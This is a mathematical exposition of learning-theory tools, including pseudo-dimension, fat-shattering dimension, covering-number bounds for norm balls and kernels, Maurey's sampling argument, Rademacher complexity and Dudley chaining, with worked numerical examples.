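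Much of this material has computer-checked proofs. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) formalises the Rademacher bound in the proof assistant Lean. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a Lean library of more than 1,000 results, including bounds on the covering numbers of Euclidean and L1 balls and the result that a maximal packing is a cover.

For the linear class with absolute loss, a direct calculation gives a smaller bound on the Rademacher complexity than a cover does. The supremum of w(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ over w in [−1, 1] is |(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ|, whose expectation is at most 1/√n, and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 does not increase the Rademacher complexity. At n = 10,000, Rad(G) is therefore at most 0.01, whereas a single cover with η = 0.002 gives 0.037. McDiarmid's inequality, applied in each direction with failure probability 0.025, then bounds the uniform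 deviation by 0.020 + 0.027 = 0.047, compared with 0.078 from the direct cover and 0.33 from Pollard's theorem. Hoeffding's inequality also gives 0.027 for one fixed function with this loss, so allowing every w in [−1, 1] adds only 0.020.

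## Pseudo-dimension and fat-shattering dimension

Pseudo-dimension and fat-shattering dimension both measure the richness of a class of real-valued functions. When finite, they bound the covering numbers for every sample, as Pollard's theorem requires. Pseudo-dimension suits classes with a limited number of terms, and fat-shattering dimension suits classes with a limited norm. *Learning Internal Representations* (2019) credits David Haussler with naming the pseudo-dimension in 1992 and Pollard with essentially defining it in 1984. Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced fat-shattering dimension to learning theory in the 1990s.

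### Shattering with thresholds

A class of yes-or-no functions shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For real-valued functions, thresholds turn values into labels. A class F pseudo-shatters the points x₁, …, xₘ if there are thresholds t₁, …, tₘ such that, for every subset of the points, some f in F has f(xᵢ) > tᵢ on the subset and f(xᵢ) ≤ tᵢ elsewhere. The thresholds can differ from point to point but must be the same for all 2ᵐ subsets. The pseudo-dimension v is the size of the largest set F pseudo-shatters, or infinity if there is no largest size.

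The constant functions, for example, have v = 1. They pseudo-shatter any single point, but they cannot pseudo-shatter two points, because no constant is both at most t₁ and greater than t₂ when the thresholds satisfy t₁ ≤ t₂.

The pseudo-dimension of F equals the VC dimension of the regions under the graphs of its functions, because the region under the graph of f contains a pair (x, t) exactly when f(x) > t. A shattered set cannot contain two pairs with the same x, because any region that contains the pair with the larger t also contains the other.

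### Vector spaces of functions

The pseudo-dimension of a d-dimensional vector space of functions is d. It is at least d because for any such space there are d points at which the functions can take every combination of values, so with all thresholds at zero they realise every pattern of signs.

To show that the pseudo-dimension is at most d, take any d + 1 points and thresholds. The vectors (f(x₁), …, f(x_{d+1})) form a subspace of dimension at most d, so there are coefficients aᵢ, not all zero, with Σᵢ aᵢ f(xᵢ) = 0 for every f. Reversing all the signs if necessary, we can assume that Σᵢ aᵢtᵢ ≥ 0, and that some aᵢ is positive if this sum is zero. Suppose that some f has f(xᵢ) > tᵢ wherever aᵢ > 0 and f(xᵢ) ≤ tᵢ elsewhere. Then Σᵢ aᵢ(f(xᵢ) − tᵢ) is at least 0, and strictly positive if any aᵢ is positive. But this sum equals −Σᵢ aᵢtᵢ, which is at most 0, and strictly negative if no aᵢ is positive.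 This contradiction shows that the class cannot realise the pattern.

The linear functions θ·x on d features therefore have pseudo-dimension d, or d + 1 with an intercept. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, which use the term VC-subgraph class, give the weaker upper bound d + 1 for the span of d functions.

Pollard's theorem applies to the losses rather than the predictions. For a fixed label, the logistic loss either always rises or always falls with θ·x, so a threshold on the loss corresponds to a threshold on the prediction, and the loss class has the same pseudo-dimension as F. The tube loss of support vector regression falls and then rises, so the same argument does not apply, but one can cover the predictions first and then use the Lipschitz constant to cover the losses.

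### Haussler's covering bounds

Suppose that the functions take values in [0, M] and have pseudo-dimension v. Haussler's 1992 bound on the packing number in the distance d₁ is

D(η) < 2 [(2eM/η) log(2eM/η)]ᵛ,

where e ≈ 2.718. His later bound removes the logarithm:

D(η) ≤ e(v + 1)(2eM/η)ᵛ.

Both bounds hold for every sample, and they also bound the covering number because N₁(η) ≤ D(η). Haussler proved the later bound for binary-valued functions, and it extends to real-valued functions if each function is replaced by the region under its graph. A threshold t drawn uniformly from [0, M] falls between f(x) and g(x) with probability |f(x) − g(x)|/M. If f and g are more than η apart, a random pair (x, t) therefore lies in exactly one of their regions with probability greater than α = η/M.

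Both proofs use Sauer's lemma, by which a class of VC dimension v produces at most (em/v)ᵛ labellings of m ≥ v points. The proof of the 1992 bound takes D regions that pairwise disagree with probability above α, and draws m random pairs. Two given regions label all m pairs alike with probability at most exp(−αm). If m = log(2D)/α, each region shares its labelling with another with probability at most one half, so some draw produces at least D/2 different labellings. By Sauer's lemma, D/2 is at most (e log(2D)/(αv))ᵛ. Solving for D gives the bound, whose extra logarithm comes from log(2D).

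The proof of the later bound picks one of the D regions at random and looks at its labels on m random pairs. In the graph whose edges join labellings that differ at a single pair, a class of VC dimension v has at most v edges per labelling, so the last label, given the other m − 1, has an average variance of at most v/m. The first m − 1 labels sort the regions into at most C groups, where C is the bound from Sauer's lemma. Different regions in the same group disagree at a new pair with probability above α, so the average variance is at least (α/2)(1 − C/D). Taking m = 2(v + 1)/α, rounded up, gives D ≤ (v + 1)C, which is at most e(v + 1)(2e/α)ᵛ.

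Neither bound depends on n. Sauer's lemma alone leaves a factor of log n in the metric entropy bound for a binary class, and Haussler's result replaces that factor with log(1/η) (*Theoretical Foundations of Machine Learning*, 2023).

Inserting the later bound into Pollard's theorem at η = ε/8 gives

P(sup |R̂(g) − R(g)| > ε) ≤ 8e(v + 1)(16eM/ε)ᵛ exp(−nε²/(128M²)).

The right-hand side falls to δ when

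n = (128M²/ε²) [v log(16eM/ε) + log(8e(v + 1)/δ)].

For v = 10, M = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bracket is 60.8 + 8.5 = 69.2, so the theorem gives a sample size of about 886,000. The 1992 bound gives 1.08 million. Subtracting ½ from every loss reduces the 886,000 to about 222,000. Without this subtraction, each additional unit of pseudo-dimension adds about 78,000 examples.

### Three hard cases

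The functions x ↦ sin(ωx) have one parameter but infinite pseudo-dimension. Take the points xᵢ = 2⁻ⁱ for i = 1, …, m, with all thresholds at zero. For any pattern, let cᵢ = 0 where the function should be positive and cᵢ = 1 where it should be negative, and set

ω = π(1 + Σⱼ cⱼ 2ʲ).

In the product ωxᵢ, the terms with j > i are multiples of 2π, so they do not change the sine. The term with j = i contributes πcᵢ, and the rest add up to an angle strictly between 0 and π. The sine is therefore positive when cᵢ = 0 and negative when cᵢ = 1. For the pattern positive, negative, positive at ½, ¼ and ⅛, the formula gives ω = 5π, and the three sines are 1, −0.71 and 0.92.

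Uniform convergence fails for this class too. If the inputs satisfy no nontrivial linear relation with integer coefficients, as with the square roots of different primes, Kronecker's theorem implies that some ω brings the sines as close as we like to any pattern of +1 and −1. If we require |ω| ≤ Ω, the class has small covers again, with about Ω/η functions being enough for inputs in [0, 1].

Non-decreasing functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] also have infinite pseudo-dimension. With thresholds tᵢ = i/(m + 1) at m points in increasing order, a function can pass slightly above or below each threshold, in any pattern, and still increase from point to point. But the class has finite covers on every sample. Rounding the values to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 moves them by at most 0.1, and a non-decreasing sequence of these five levels is determined by the four places where it changes level. There are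 at most (n + 1)⁴ such sequences, so the metric entropy at η = 0.1 is at most 4 log(n + 1), or 36.8 for n = 10,000.

The uniform deviation of this class is no larger than that of the threshold functions. Any f with values in [0, 1] is the average, over t from 0 to 1, of the functions that equal 1 where f(x) > t and 0 elsewhere. If f is non-decreasing, these are threshold functions, and the deviation of an average is at most the largest deviation among the functions averaged. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the uniform deviation is therefore at most 0.014, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound for threshold functions.

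The third case is a norm ball, the set of functions θ·x on d features with ‖θ‖ ≤ B. Its pseudo-dimension is d for every B > 0. If d inputs are linearly independent and all thresholds are zero, each pattern of strict signs has a θ that produces it, and scaling that θ to length B changes no sign. For B = 10⁻⁶ and inputs of length at most 1, every prediction is within 10⁻⁶ of zero, but the pseudo-dimension is the same as for B = 10⁶.

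### Penalties on norms and penalties on terms

The pseudo-dimension alone cannot capture the effect of a norm penalty. In Haussler's bound, the radius of the norm ball enters only through the range M, which appears inside a logarithm multiplied by the pseudo-dimension v. For the Gaussian kernel, every ball of positive radius has infinite pseudo-dimension, so the bound is vacuous.

A penalty on the number of terms changes the pseudo-dimension. Polynomials in one variable of degree at most k have pseudo-dimension v = k + 1, so a penalty on the degree is a penalty on v. For linear functions with at most k non-zero weights out of d, one can cover the functions on each set of k features separately and take the union of the covers. The covering number is then at most the covering number for k features times the number of ways to choose k features from d.

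With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the number of choices is about 2.6 × 10²³, and its logarithm is 53.9. For losses in [0, 1] that are monotone in the prediction, with ε and δ as before, the required sample size rises from 886,000 to about 1.58 million. Allowing all 1,000 weights to be non-zero would raise it to about 78 million. This calculation does not apply directly to the L1 penalty, which limits the sum of the weights' absolute values rather than the number of non-zero weights.

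Pseudo-dimension can also be useful for norm penalties when applied to the choice of penalty weights, as in *Provably tuning the ElasticNet across instances* (Balcan, Khodak and colleagues, 2022).

### Fat-shattering dimension

Fat-shattering adds a margin γ > 0 to the definition. A class fat-shatters x₁, …, xₘ at scale γ if there are thresholds t₁, …, tₘ such that, for every subset of the points, some f in the class satisfies f(xᵢ) ≥ tᵢ + γ on the subset and f(xᵢ) ≤ tᵢ − γ elsewhere. The fat-shattering dimension fat_γ is the largest such m. It never increases as γ grows, and it approaches the pseudo-dimension as γ tends to zero.

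For non-decreasing functions with values in [0, 1], fat_γ is 1/(2γ), rounded down. Shattering requires a function that is at least γ above the threshold at one point and at least γ below the threshold at the next. A non-decreasing function can do this only if the second threshold is at least 2γ above the first. Since all thresholds must also lie between γ and 1 − γ, at most 1/(2γ) points can be shattered. At γ = 0.1, the dimension is 5.

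For a Euclidean ball, take the functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B and inputs with ‖x‖ ≤ r. Then

fat_γ ≤ (Br/γ)².

To prove this, suppose that the class fat-shatters m points, and let s₁, …, sₘ be any signs. We can assume that Σᵢ sᵢtᵢ ≥ 0, reversing all the signs if necessary. Some w in the ball satisfies sᵢ(w·xᵢ − tᵢ) ≥ γ for every i. Adding these inequalities gives w·Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ ≥ mγ, so B‖Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ‖ ≥ mγ. The reversal does not affect this norm, so the inequality holds for every choice of signs. If the signs are independent fair coin flips, the cross terms of ‖Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ‖² average to zero, so its mean is Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ mr². Some choice of signs therefore has ‖Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ r√m. Hence mγ ≤ Br√m, which gives the bound.

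The bound does not depend on the number of features, and its proof uses only inner products, so it also holds in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. With B = r = 1 and γ = 0.1, the fat-shattering dimension is at most 100, even for a million features. Orthogonal inputs of length r attain the bound, up to rounding, if there are enough features. With B = 10⁻⁶ and the same r and γ, the fat-shattering dimension is zero, while the pseudo-dimension is still d.

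Fat-shattering dimension also has a geometric description for convex classes. On a fixed sample, the values (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) of the functions in a norm ball form a convex set that is symmetric about zero. *Entropy and the combinatorial dimension* describes the shattering dimension of such a set as the largest number of coordinates onto which its projection contains a cube of a given side, 2γ in the notation used here. For a norm ball the set is an ellipsoid, and short axes can prevent its projection from containing the cube, whereas pseudo-dimension counts every axis of non-zero length.

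### The characterisation of uniform convergence

Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* that a class of functions with values in [0, 1] has distribution-free uniform convergence if and only if its fat-shattering dimension fat_γ is finite for every γ > 0. Distribution-free uniform convergence means that, for every ε > 0, the probability of a uniform deviation above ε at some sample size of n or more tends to zero as n grows, at a rate that does not depend on the distribution.

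One direction has a short proof. Suppose that fat_γ is infinite, fix n, and let the distribution be uniform over a shattered set of N points, with N much larger than n. For any sample, the class contains a function that is high on the sample and low elsewhere, and another that does the reverse. Let Δ be the average threshold on the sample minus the average over all N points. The first function's empirical risk exceeds its risk by about 2γ + Δ, and the second's risk exceeds its empirical risk by about 2γ − Δ. At least one of these gaps is 2γ or more, up to an error of order n/N, so the uniform deviation is at least about 2γ for every n.

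To prove the other direction, Alon and colleagues round the values to a grid and extend Sauer's lemma to functions with finitely many values. They find that the metric entropy in d∞ grows at most like log² n when fat_γ is finite at a suitable scale. This growth is much slower than linear, so symmetrisation and a union bound give convergence.

Finite pseudo-dimension is thus sufficient but not necessary for uniform convergence of a bounded class. Non-decreasing functions show this, as does an example from Alon and colleagues, the class of functions on the positive integers with 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ e⁻ˣ. Its pseudo-dimension is infinite because it can realise every pattern on any number of points if the thresholds are small enough. At scale γ, a shattered set can contain only points with e⁻ˣ ≥ 2γ, so fat_γ is log(1/(2γ)) rounded down, which is 3 at γ = 0.01.

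### Scale and logarithmic factors

The theorem also has a version for a single scale. Alon and colleagues showed that if fat_γ is finite, the uniform deviation eventually falls to at most 24γ. The constant cannot be below 2, by the argument with N shattered points. Aiyer and colleagues reached 2 in 2026, when they showed that the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale above γ if and only if large enough samples bring the uniform deviation within any accuracy above 2γ. Their paper puts half of its scale parameter on each side of the threshold, so its parameter is twice the γ used here.

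Aiyer and colleagues also answered a question from the paper by Alon and colleagues, whether log² n could be reduced to log n. If γ\* is the scale above which fat_γ is finite, the entropy in d∞ grows in proportion to n at scales below γ\*, at most like log² n between γ\* and 4γ\*, and at most like log n above 4γ\*. Between γ\* and 2γ\*, the entropy of some classes grows like a power of log n arbitrarily close to 2.

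Other work has removed logarithms from the sample size. For losses in [0, 1], the best bound before 2023 was of order

(1/ε²) [fat_{ε/5} log²(1/ε) + log(1/δ)].

*An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice, 2023) removed the factor log²(1/ε), which is 5.3 at ε = 0.1 and 21 at ε = 0.01. The new bound uses the dimension at scale cε and has a constant in front, but neither c nor the leading constant is specified. The proof uses chaining, which approximates each function by a sequence of members of finer and finer covers and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the successive differences. These differences are small at the scales where the covers are large.

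In October 2026, *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* achieved the best scale and the best rate together. If d = fat_γ, then order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to bring the uniform deviation to 2γ + ε, and some classes need that many. The proof builds covers by repeated correction. Suppose that a representative g is within γ + s of a function f at most of the sample points. Each point gets the mark +1 if f is at least γ above g, −1 if f is at least γ below g, and no mark otherwise. As f varies, these marks cannot shatter more than d points, because the class would then fat-shatter the same points with the values of g as thresholds. A short list of correction patterns is therefore enough for all the functions near g. Adding s/2 times the right pattern to g halves the excess s at most of the points.

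Removing a logarithm from a bound can increase the required sample size at moderate accuracy. The paper quotes an earlier chaining bound with a constant of 10. Combining it with Haussler's later bound, for losses in [0, 1] with v = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, gives a sample size of about 547,000. Pollard's theorem gives 222,000 after subtracting ½ from the losses. With these constants, chaining gives a smaller sample size only when ε is below about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

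For norm balls, a bound that uses the fat-shattering dimension at only one scale also has a poor rate. If we substitute (Br/γ)² for the dimension in the bound of Colomboni and colleagues, with Br = 1 and γ proportional to ε, we get a sample size of order 1/ε⁴. Chaining with the dimension at every scale reduces this to order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, because the dimension of a norm ball is much smaller at coarse scales.

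## Linear and kernel functions of bounded norm

A limit on the norm of the weights can replace a limit on the number of features. If the weights have L1 norm at most a, and no input coordinate exceeds b in absolute value, the metric entropy of the linear functions w·x grows only with the logarithm of the number of features d. If the Euclidean norms of the weights and inputs are bounded instead, the entropy need not depend on d, so the same bounds hold for kernel methods, whose function spaces can have infinite dimension. A single cover of such a class gives a uniform deviation bound of order n^(−1/4). Combining covers at many scales, or calculating the Rademacher complexity directly, improves this to about n^(−1/2).

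### Maurey's sampling argument

Tong Zhang proved in 2002 that, for the functions w·x with ‖w‖₁ ≤ a and any sample whose inputs satisfy ‖x‖∞ ≤ b,

log₂ N₂(η) ≤ ⌈a²b²/η²⌉ log₂(2d + 1).

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and the base-2 logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify one member of the cover. Zhang had stated the bound three years earlier in *Some Theoretical Results Concerning the Convergence of Compositions of Regularized Linear Functions*, as a generalisation of a theorem of Peter Bartlett. The main lemma comes from Bernard Maurey, whose unpublished argument Gilles Pisier wrote up in 1980.

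The idea is to approximate w·x by an average of k randomly chosen functions, each of which uses only one feature. Fix w, and draw a random function g as follows. With probability |wⱼ|/a, let g(x) = a·sign(wⱼ)·xⱼ. With the remaining probability, 1 − ‖w‖₁/a, let g = 0. The expected value of g(x) is then

Σⱼ (|wⱼ|/a) · a·sign(wⱼ)·xⱼ = w·x.

Now draw k such functions independently and let ḡ be their average. At each sample point xᵢ, the value g(xᵢ) lies between −ab and ab, so its variance is at most a²b², and the variance of ḡ(xᵢ) is at most a²b²/k. Averaging over the sample gives

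E d₂(ḡ, w·x)² ≤ a²b²/k.

A random quantity cannot always exceed its mean, so at least one outcome of the k draws lies within ab/√k of w·x. If k = ⌈a²b²/η²⌉, this distance is at most η.

Each draw gives one of 2d + 1 functions, which are axⱼ or −axⱼ for some feature j, or zero. These functions are the same for every w, and only their probabilities differ. There are therefore at most (2d + 1)ᵏ possible averages, and they form an η-cover of the class.

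For example, let a = 5 and w = (3, −1.5). Each draw gives 5x₁ with probability 0.6, −5x₂ with probability 0.3 and zero with probability 0.1. If 100 draws give these functions 58, 31 and 11 times, their average is 2.9x₁ − 1.55x₂. For inputs in [−1, 1], this is within 0.15 of the target, 3x₁ − 1.5x₂.

The proof needs only one good outcome of the random draws, but most outcomes are nearly as good. *Neural tangent kernels, transportation mappings, and universal approximation* (2019) combines Maurey's variance calculation with McDiarmid's inequality to get a high-probability guarantee. Here, changing one draw moves ḡ by at most 2ab/k, so with probability at least 1 − δ the distance is at most (ab/√k)(1 + √(2 log(1/δ))). *Learning finite-dimensional coding schemes with nonlinear reconstruction maps* (2018) uses the same random draw to cover an L1 ball of vectors, rather than a class of prediction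 functions, by small Euclidean balls.

### Comparison with the volume bound

The older way to cover a norm ball is to compare volumes. If ‖u − w‖₁ ≤ η/b, the predictions u·x and w·x differ by at most η at every input. Take as many weight vectors as possible in the ball of radius a that are pairwise more than η/b apart. The L1 balls of radius η/(2b) around them are disjoint and fit inside a ball of radius a + η/(2b). Dividing the volumes gives

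log₂ N(η) ≤ d log₂(1 + 2ab/η).

This bound is proportional to d, whereas Maurey's argument gives a bound proportional to log d. For a = 5, b = 1 and η = 0.1, Maurey's argument uses k = 2,500 draws, and the bounds in bits are as follows.

| Features d | Volume bound | Maurey, (2d + 1)ᵏ averages | Maurey, distinct averages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,700 | 27,000 | 3,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.7 million | 52,000 | 28,000 |

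With the simple count (2d + 1)ᵏ, Maurey's bound becomes smaller than the volume bound at about 5,000 features. But this count includes the same average more than once when its draws can be put in a different order. Tulabandhula and Rudin (2014), in *Generalization Bounds for Learning with Linear, Polygonal, Quadratic and Conic Side Knowledge*, count only the vectors of integers whose absolute values add up to at most k. The last column uses their count, Σᵢ 2ⁱ C(d, i) C(k, i), where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose i features from d. With this count, Maurey's bound is smaller even for 1,000 features.

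At fine scales the volume bound is smaller, because it grows only like log(1/η) while Maurey's bound grows like 1/η². For a million features and η = 0.001, the simple count gives 523 million bits and the volume bound gives 13 million.

Tulabandhula and Rudin use covers to measure the value of side knowledge about the labels. For a Euclidean ball, they show that adding a linear constraint multiplies the volume bound by the fraction of the volume that remains. Their constraint requires a fixed linear function of the weights to be at most 1. Zero weights satisfy it, so at least half of the ball always remains, and the constraint lowers the logarithm of the bound by at most one bit, out of 6,700 in the example with 1,000 features.

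### Euclidean norms

The sampling argument also works for ‖w‖₂ ≤ a and ‖x‖₂ ≤ b, if we draw features with larger values more often. Let Lⱼ be the root mean square of feature j over the sample. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σⱼ |wⱼ|Lⱼ ≤ ab. Draw feature j with probability |wⱼ|Lⱼ/(ab), and let g(x) = (ab/Lⱼ)·sign(wⱼ)·xⱼ. The mean of g(x) is again w·x, and the root mean square of g over the sample is at most ab. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the bound is the same as for the L1 ball.

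For Euclidean norms, n can replace d in this bound, so the factor log₂(2d + 1) becomes log₂(2n + 1). Only the part of w in the span of the n inputs affects the sample values, and we can rotate the axes so that only the first n coordinates of the inputs can be non-zero. This rotation preserves Euclidean lengths. The same step fails for the L1 norm, which can change under rotation.

One can also remove both logarithms. Zhang improved the Euclidean bound with the singular value decomposition, which finds the axes of the ellipsoid formed by the sample values of the functions in the ball. One version of the argument has three steps:

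1. In the distance d₂, the squares of the half-axes α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … add up to at most a²b². Let s = η/√2. Setting the coordinates along all half-axes shorter than s to zero moves each point by at most s.
2. At most a²b²/s² = 2a²b²/η² axes remain, because each contributes at least s² to the sum of squares.
3. Comparing volumes shows that the product of the factors 3αⱼ/s over the remaining axes is enough points to cover what is left at scale s. Given the limit on the sum of squares, this product is at most 3 to the power 2a²b²/η².

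The errors in the first and third steps are at right angles, so the total distance is at most √(s² + s²) = η. Hence

log₂ N₂(η) ≤ 2 log₂ 3 · a²b²/η² ≈ 3.2 a²b²/η²,

which contains neither d nor n. For a = 5, b = 1 and η = 0.1 it gives about 7,900 bits. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, derive a bound of the same order from Sudakov's inequality, which limits the covering number of a class by its ability to match random noise. Their constant is unspecified.

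Zhang shows that dimension-free bounds also exist for L1 balls if the p-norm of the inputs, (Σⱼ |xⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), is bounded for some finite p, which is a stronger condition than a limit on each coordinate. Zhang offers this as a possible explanation of why boosting, which combines many simple classifiers, often keeps improving as their number grows. A bound with a factor of log d does not explain this improvement.

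### Maximum distance and mistake bounds

Pollard's theorem requires covers only in the average distance d₁, but some arguments about classification margins require covers in the maximum distance d∞. Zhang obtained these from online learning results that bound the number of mistakes an algorithm makes when it corrects its weights after each one.

A short proof for Euclidean norms uses an update similar to that of the perceptron, an early algorithm for linear classification. Start with u = 0. If u·xᵢ differs from w·xᵢ by more than η at some sample point, add (η/b²)xᵢ to u or subtract it, whichever moves u·xᵢ towards w·xᵢ. Expanding the square shows that the correction reduces ‖w − u‖² by more than

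2(η/b²)η − (η/b²)²b² = η²/b².

This squared distance starts at a² or less and cannot become negative, so there are fewer than a²b²/η² corrections. When they stop, u·x is within η of w·x at every sample point.

The final u depends only on which examples the corrections used and with which signs. Each correction has 2n possibilities, and allowing for an early stop adds one more, so

log₂ N∞(η) ≤ ⌈a²b²/η²⌉ log₂(2n + 1).

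The mistake-bound argument builds each member of the cover from training examples rather than from features, as Maurey's argument does, so its bound depends on log n instead of log d. This is useful when d is much larger than n, and essential for kernels with infinitely many features. With a = 5, b = 1, η = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 36,000 bits for any number of features.

For L1 balls in the maximum distance, both logarithms appear. Zhang has a bound based on the relative entropy of the weights, which measures how far they are from a reference distribution over the features. With a uniform reference distribution and 1,000 features, it gives about 17 million bits in the same example. Maurey's draws give a smaller figure if Hoeffding's inequality replaces the variance calculation. At one sample point, the average of k draws differs from w·xᵢ by at least η with probability at most 2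 exp(−kη²/(2a²b²)). By a union bound, some average is within η at all n points once k exceeds (2a²b²/η²) log(2n). This takes about 49,500 draws, or 540,000 bits by the simple count. The volume bound, which also holds in the maximum distance, gives only 6,700 bits for 1,000 features, but for a million features it gives 6.7 million, compared with 1.0 million from the draws.

### Kernel balls and smoothness

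A kernel function of norm at most a can be written as w·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is a possibly infinite vector of features with ‖Φ(x)‖² = k(x, x). The Euclidean bounds therefore apply with b² equal to the largest value of k(x, x), which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel. In natural logarithms, the dimension-free bound becomes

log N₂(η) ≤ 2.2 a²b² η^(−2).

This is an entropy condition of the form log N(η) ≤ c η^(−p), with p = 2. It holds for every bounded kernel, no matter how rough its functions are.

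A smoother kernel has a smaller exponent, because smooth functions cannot vary much between nearby inputs. Zhou (2002), in *The Covering Number in Learning Theory*, quotes a bound by Felipe Cucker and Steve Smale for infinitely differentiable kernels on d-dimensional inputs. For every smoothness order h,

log N(η) ≤ (aCₕ/η)^(2d/h),

where Cₕ does not depend on a or η, and N(η) refers to the largest difference over the whole input space. The exponent is p = 2d/h. With ten input features, h = 10 gives p = 2, and h = 40 gives p = ½.

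For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ²) on the unit cube, Zhou proves that the entropy grows at most like (log(a/η))^(d+1), which is slower than any power of 1/η. The bound has explicit constants. For one input feature, σ = 1, a = 5 and η = 0.1, it gives 13,600 bits, while the mistake-bound argument gives 36,000 for n = 10,000. At η = 0.001 the figures are 20,000 and 357 million. For ten input features and η = 0.1, Zhou's bound is about 4 × 10³¹ bits. Smoothness therefore helps at fine scales and in few dimensions, and the norm bound is better otherwise.

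Some earlier proofs of entropy bounds rely on the false assumption that one constant bounds all the eigenfunctions φⱼ in a kernel's expansion k(x, x′) = Σⱼ μⱼφⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′). Following a suggestion by Smale, Zhou constructed an infinitely differentiable kernel on [0, 1] whose eigenfunctions have no common bound. Zhou's method avoids the assumption by working from the Fourier transform of the kernel. *Entropy numbers of Reproducing Hilbert Space of zonal positive definite kernels* (2024) gives covering bounds for kernels on spheres and similar spaces, including the Gaussian kernel, when the coefficients in the kernel's expansion shrink geometrically.

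### The cost of using one scale

Entropy of order 1/η² leads to a slow rate if we use a single cover. In Pollard's theorem, nε²/(128M²) must exceed the entropy at scale ε/8, which is of order 1/ε². The required sample size is then of order 1/ε⁴, so the deviation shrinks only like n^(−1/4).

One example is the L1 ball with a = 5, b = 1 and d = 1,000, and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 whose values lie in an interval of length 5. Centring the loss gives M = 2.5, and Pollard's theorem with Maurey's cover then requires about 9.7 million/ε⁴ examples. For n = 10,000 this gives ε = 5.6, which is vacuous because the deviation cannot exceed 5.

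It is easier to see where the loss occurs with Rademacher complexity, the expected supremum of the signed averages (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ). From here on, Rad is its value for a fixed sample, with the expectation over the signs alone. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, instead take absolute values and include the factor 2 in the definition.

Massart's lemma sharpens the finite-class bound M√(2 log N/n) by putting a root mean square in place of the largest absolute value M. If N functions each have a root mean square of at most R on the sample, then

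Rad ≤ R √(2 log N/n).

For any s > 0, the exponential of s times the maximum is at most the sum of the N corresponding exponentials. The calculation behind Hoeffding's inequality shows that each of these has expectation at most exp(s²R²/(2n)). The expected maximum is therefore at most (log N)/s + sR²/(2n), and minimising this bound over s proves the lemma.

For an infinite class, a cover adds its approximation error η to this bound. With Maurey's cover, whose members have a root mean square of at most ab, and ignoring the rounding of k,

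Rad ≤ η + (a²b²/η) √(2 log(2d + 1)/n).

The best η makes the two terms equal and gives 2ab(2 log(2d + 1)/n)^(1/4), which again shrinks like n^(−1/4). This bound is loose because a fine cover contains many functions that differ only slightly, but Massart's lemma uses only their number N and their size ab.

### Chaining

Chaining, which Richard Dudley introduced for Gaussian processes in 1967, applies Massart's lemma to the small differences between successive approximations. Suppose that every function in F has a root mean square of at most R on the sample. Use the scales ηⱼ = R/2ʲ for j = 0, 1, …, m, with a smallest cover at each scale. At scale η₀ = R, the zero function alone is a cover. For each f, let fⱼ be the nearest member of the j-th cover, so that f₀ = 0 and

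f = (f − f_m) + (f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (f_m − f_{m−1}).

The remainder f − f_m contributes at most η_m to the Rademacher complexity. The difference fⱼ − fⱼ₋₁ has a root mean square of at most ηⱼ + ηⱼ₋₁ = 3ηⱼ. It is one of at most N₂(ηⱼ)N₂(ηⱼ₋₁) ≤ N₂(ηⱼ)² possible differences. By Massart's lemma, these differences contribute at most

3ηⱼ √(4 log N₂(ηⱼ)/n) = 6ηⱼ √(log N₂(ηⱼ)/n).

Since ηⱼ = 2(ηⱼ − ηⱼ₊₁) and the entropy rises as the scale falls, each contribution is at most 12/√n times the integral of √(log N₂(u)) from ηⱼ₊₁ to ηⱼ. Adding these integrals, and choosing m so that ηₘ₊₁ is at least α but less than 2α, gives Dudley's bound for any α below R/2:

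Rad(F) ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(log N₂(u)) du, with u running from α to R/2.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* includes a computer-checked proof with the same constants. *AI4SLT* proves a version for sub-Gaussian processes, which are families of random variables whose differences have tails no heavier than a normal variable's.

Under the entropy condition log N₂(u) ≤ c u^(−p), the integrand is proportional to u^(−p/2). If p < 2, the integral stays finite as α tends to zero, so the bound is of order n^(−1/2). If p = 2, the integral grows like log(1/α). If p > 2, it grows like a power of 1/α, and the best α is of order n^(−1/p).

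| Exponent p | One cover | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| 2 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) log n |
| 4 | n^(−1/6) | n^(−1/4) |

Bartlett and Mendelson state the same three cases, with extra logarithmic factors, for classes whose fat-shattering dimension grows like γ^(−p) as the margin γ shrinks.

The L1 ball is the borderline case, p = 2. Inserting Maurey's bound and choosing α = 3ab√(log(2d + 1)/n) gives, ignoring rounding,

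Rad ≤ 12ab √(L/n) [1 + log(√(n/L)/6)], with L = log(2d + 1).

This bound's better rate makes it smaller than the single-cover bound only when n is very large, above about 6.6 million with 1,000 features. For much larger n, the logarithm stops growing if we use the volume bound instead of Maurey's at scales below about ab/√d, where the volume bound is smaller.

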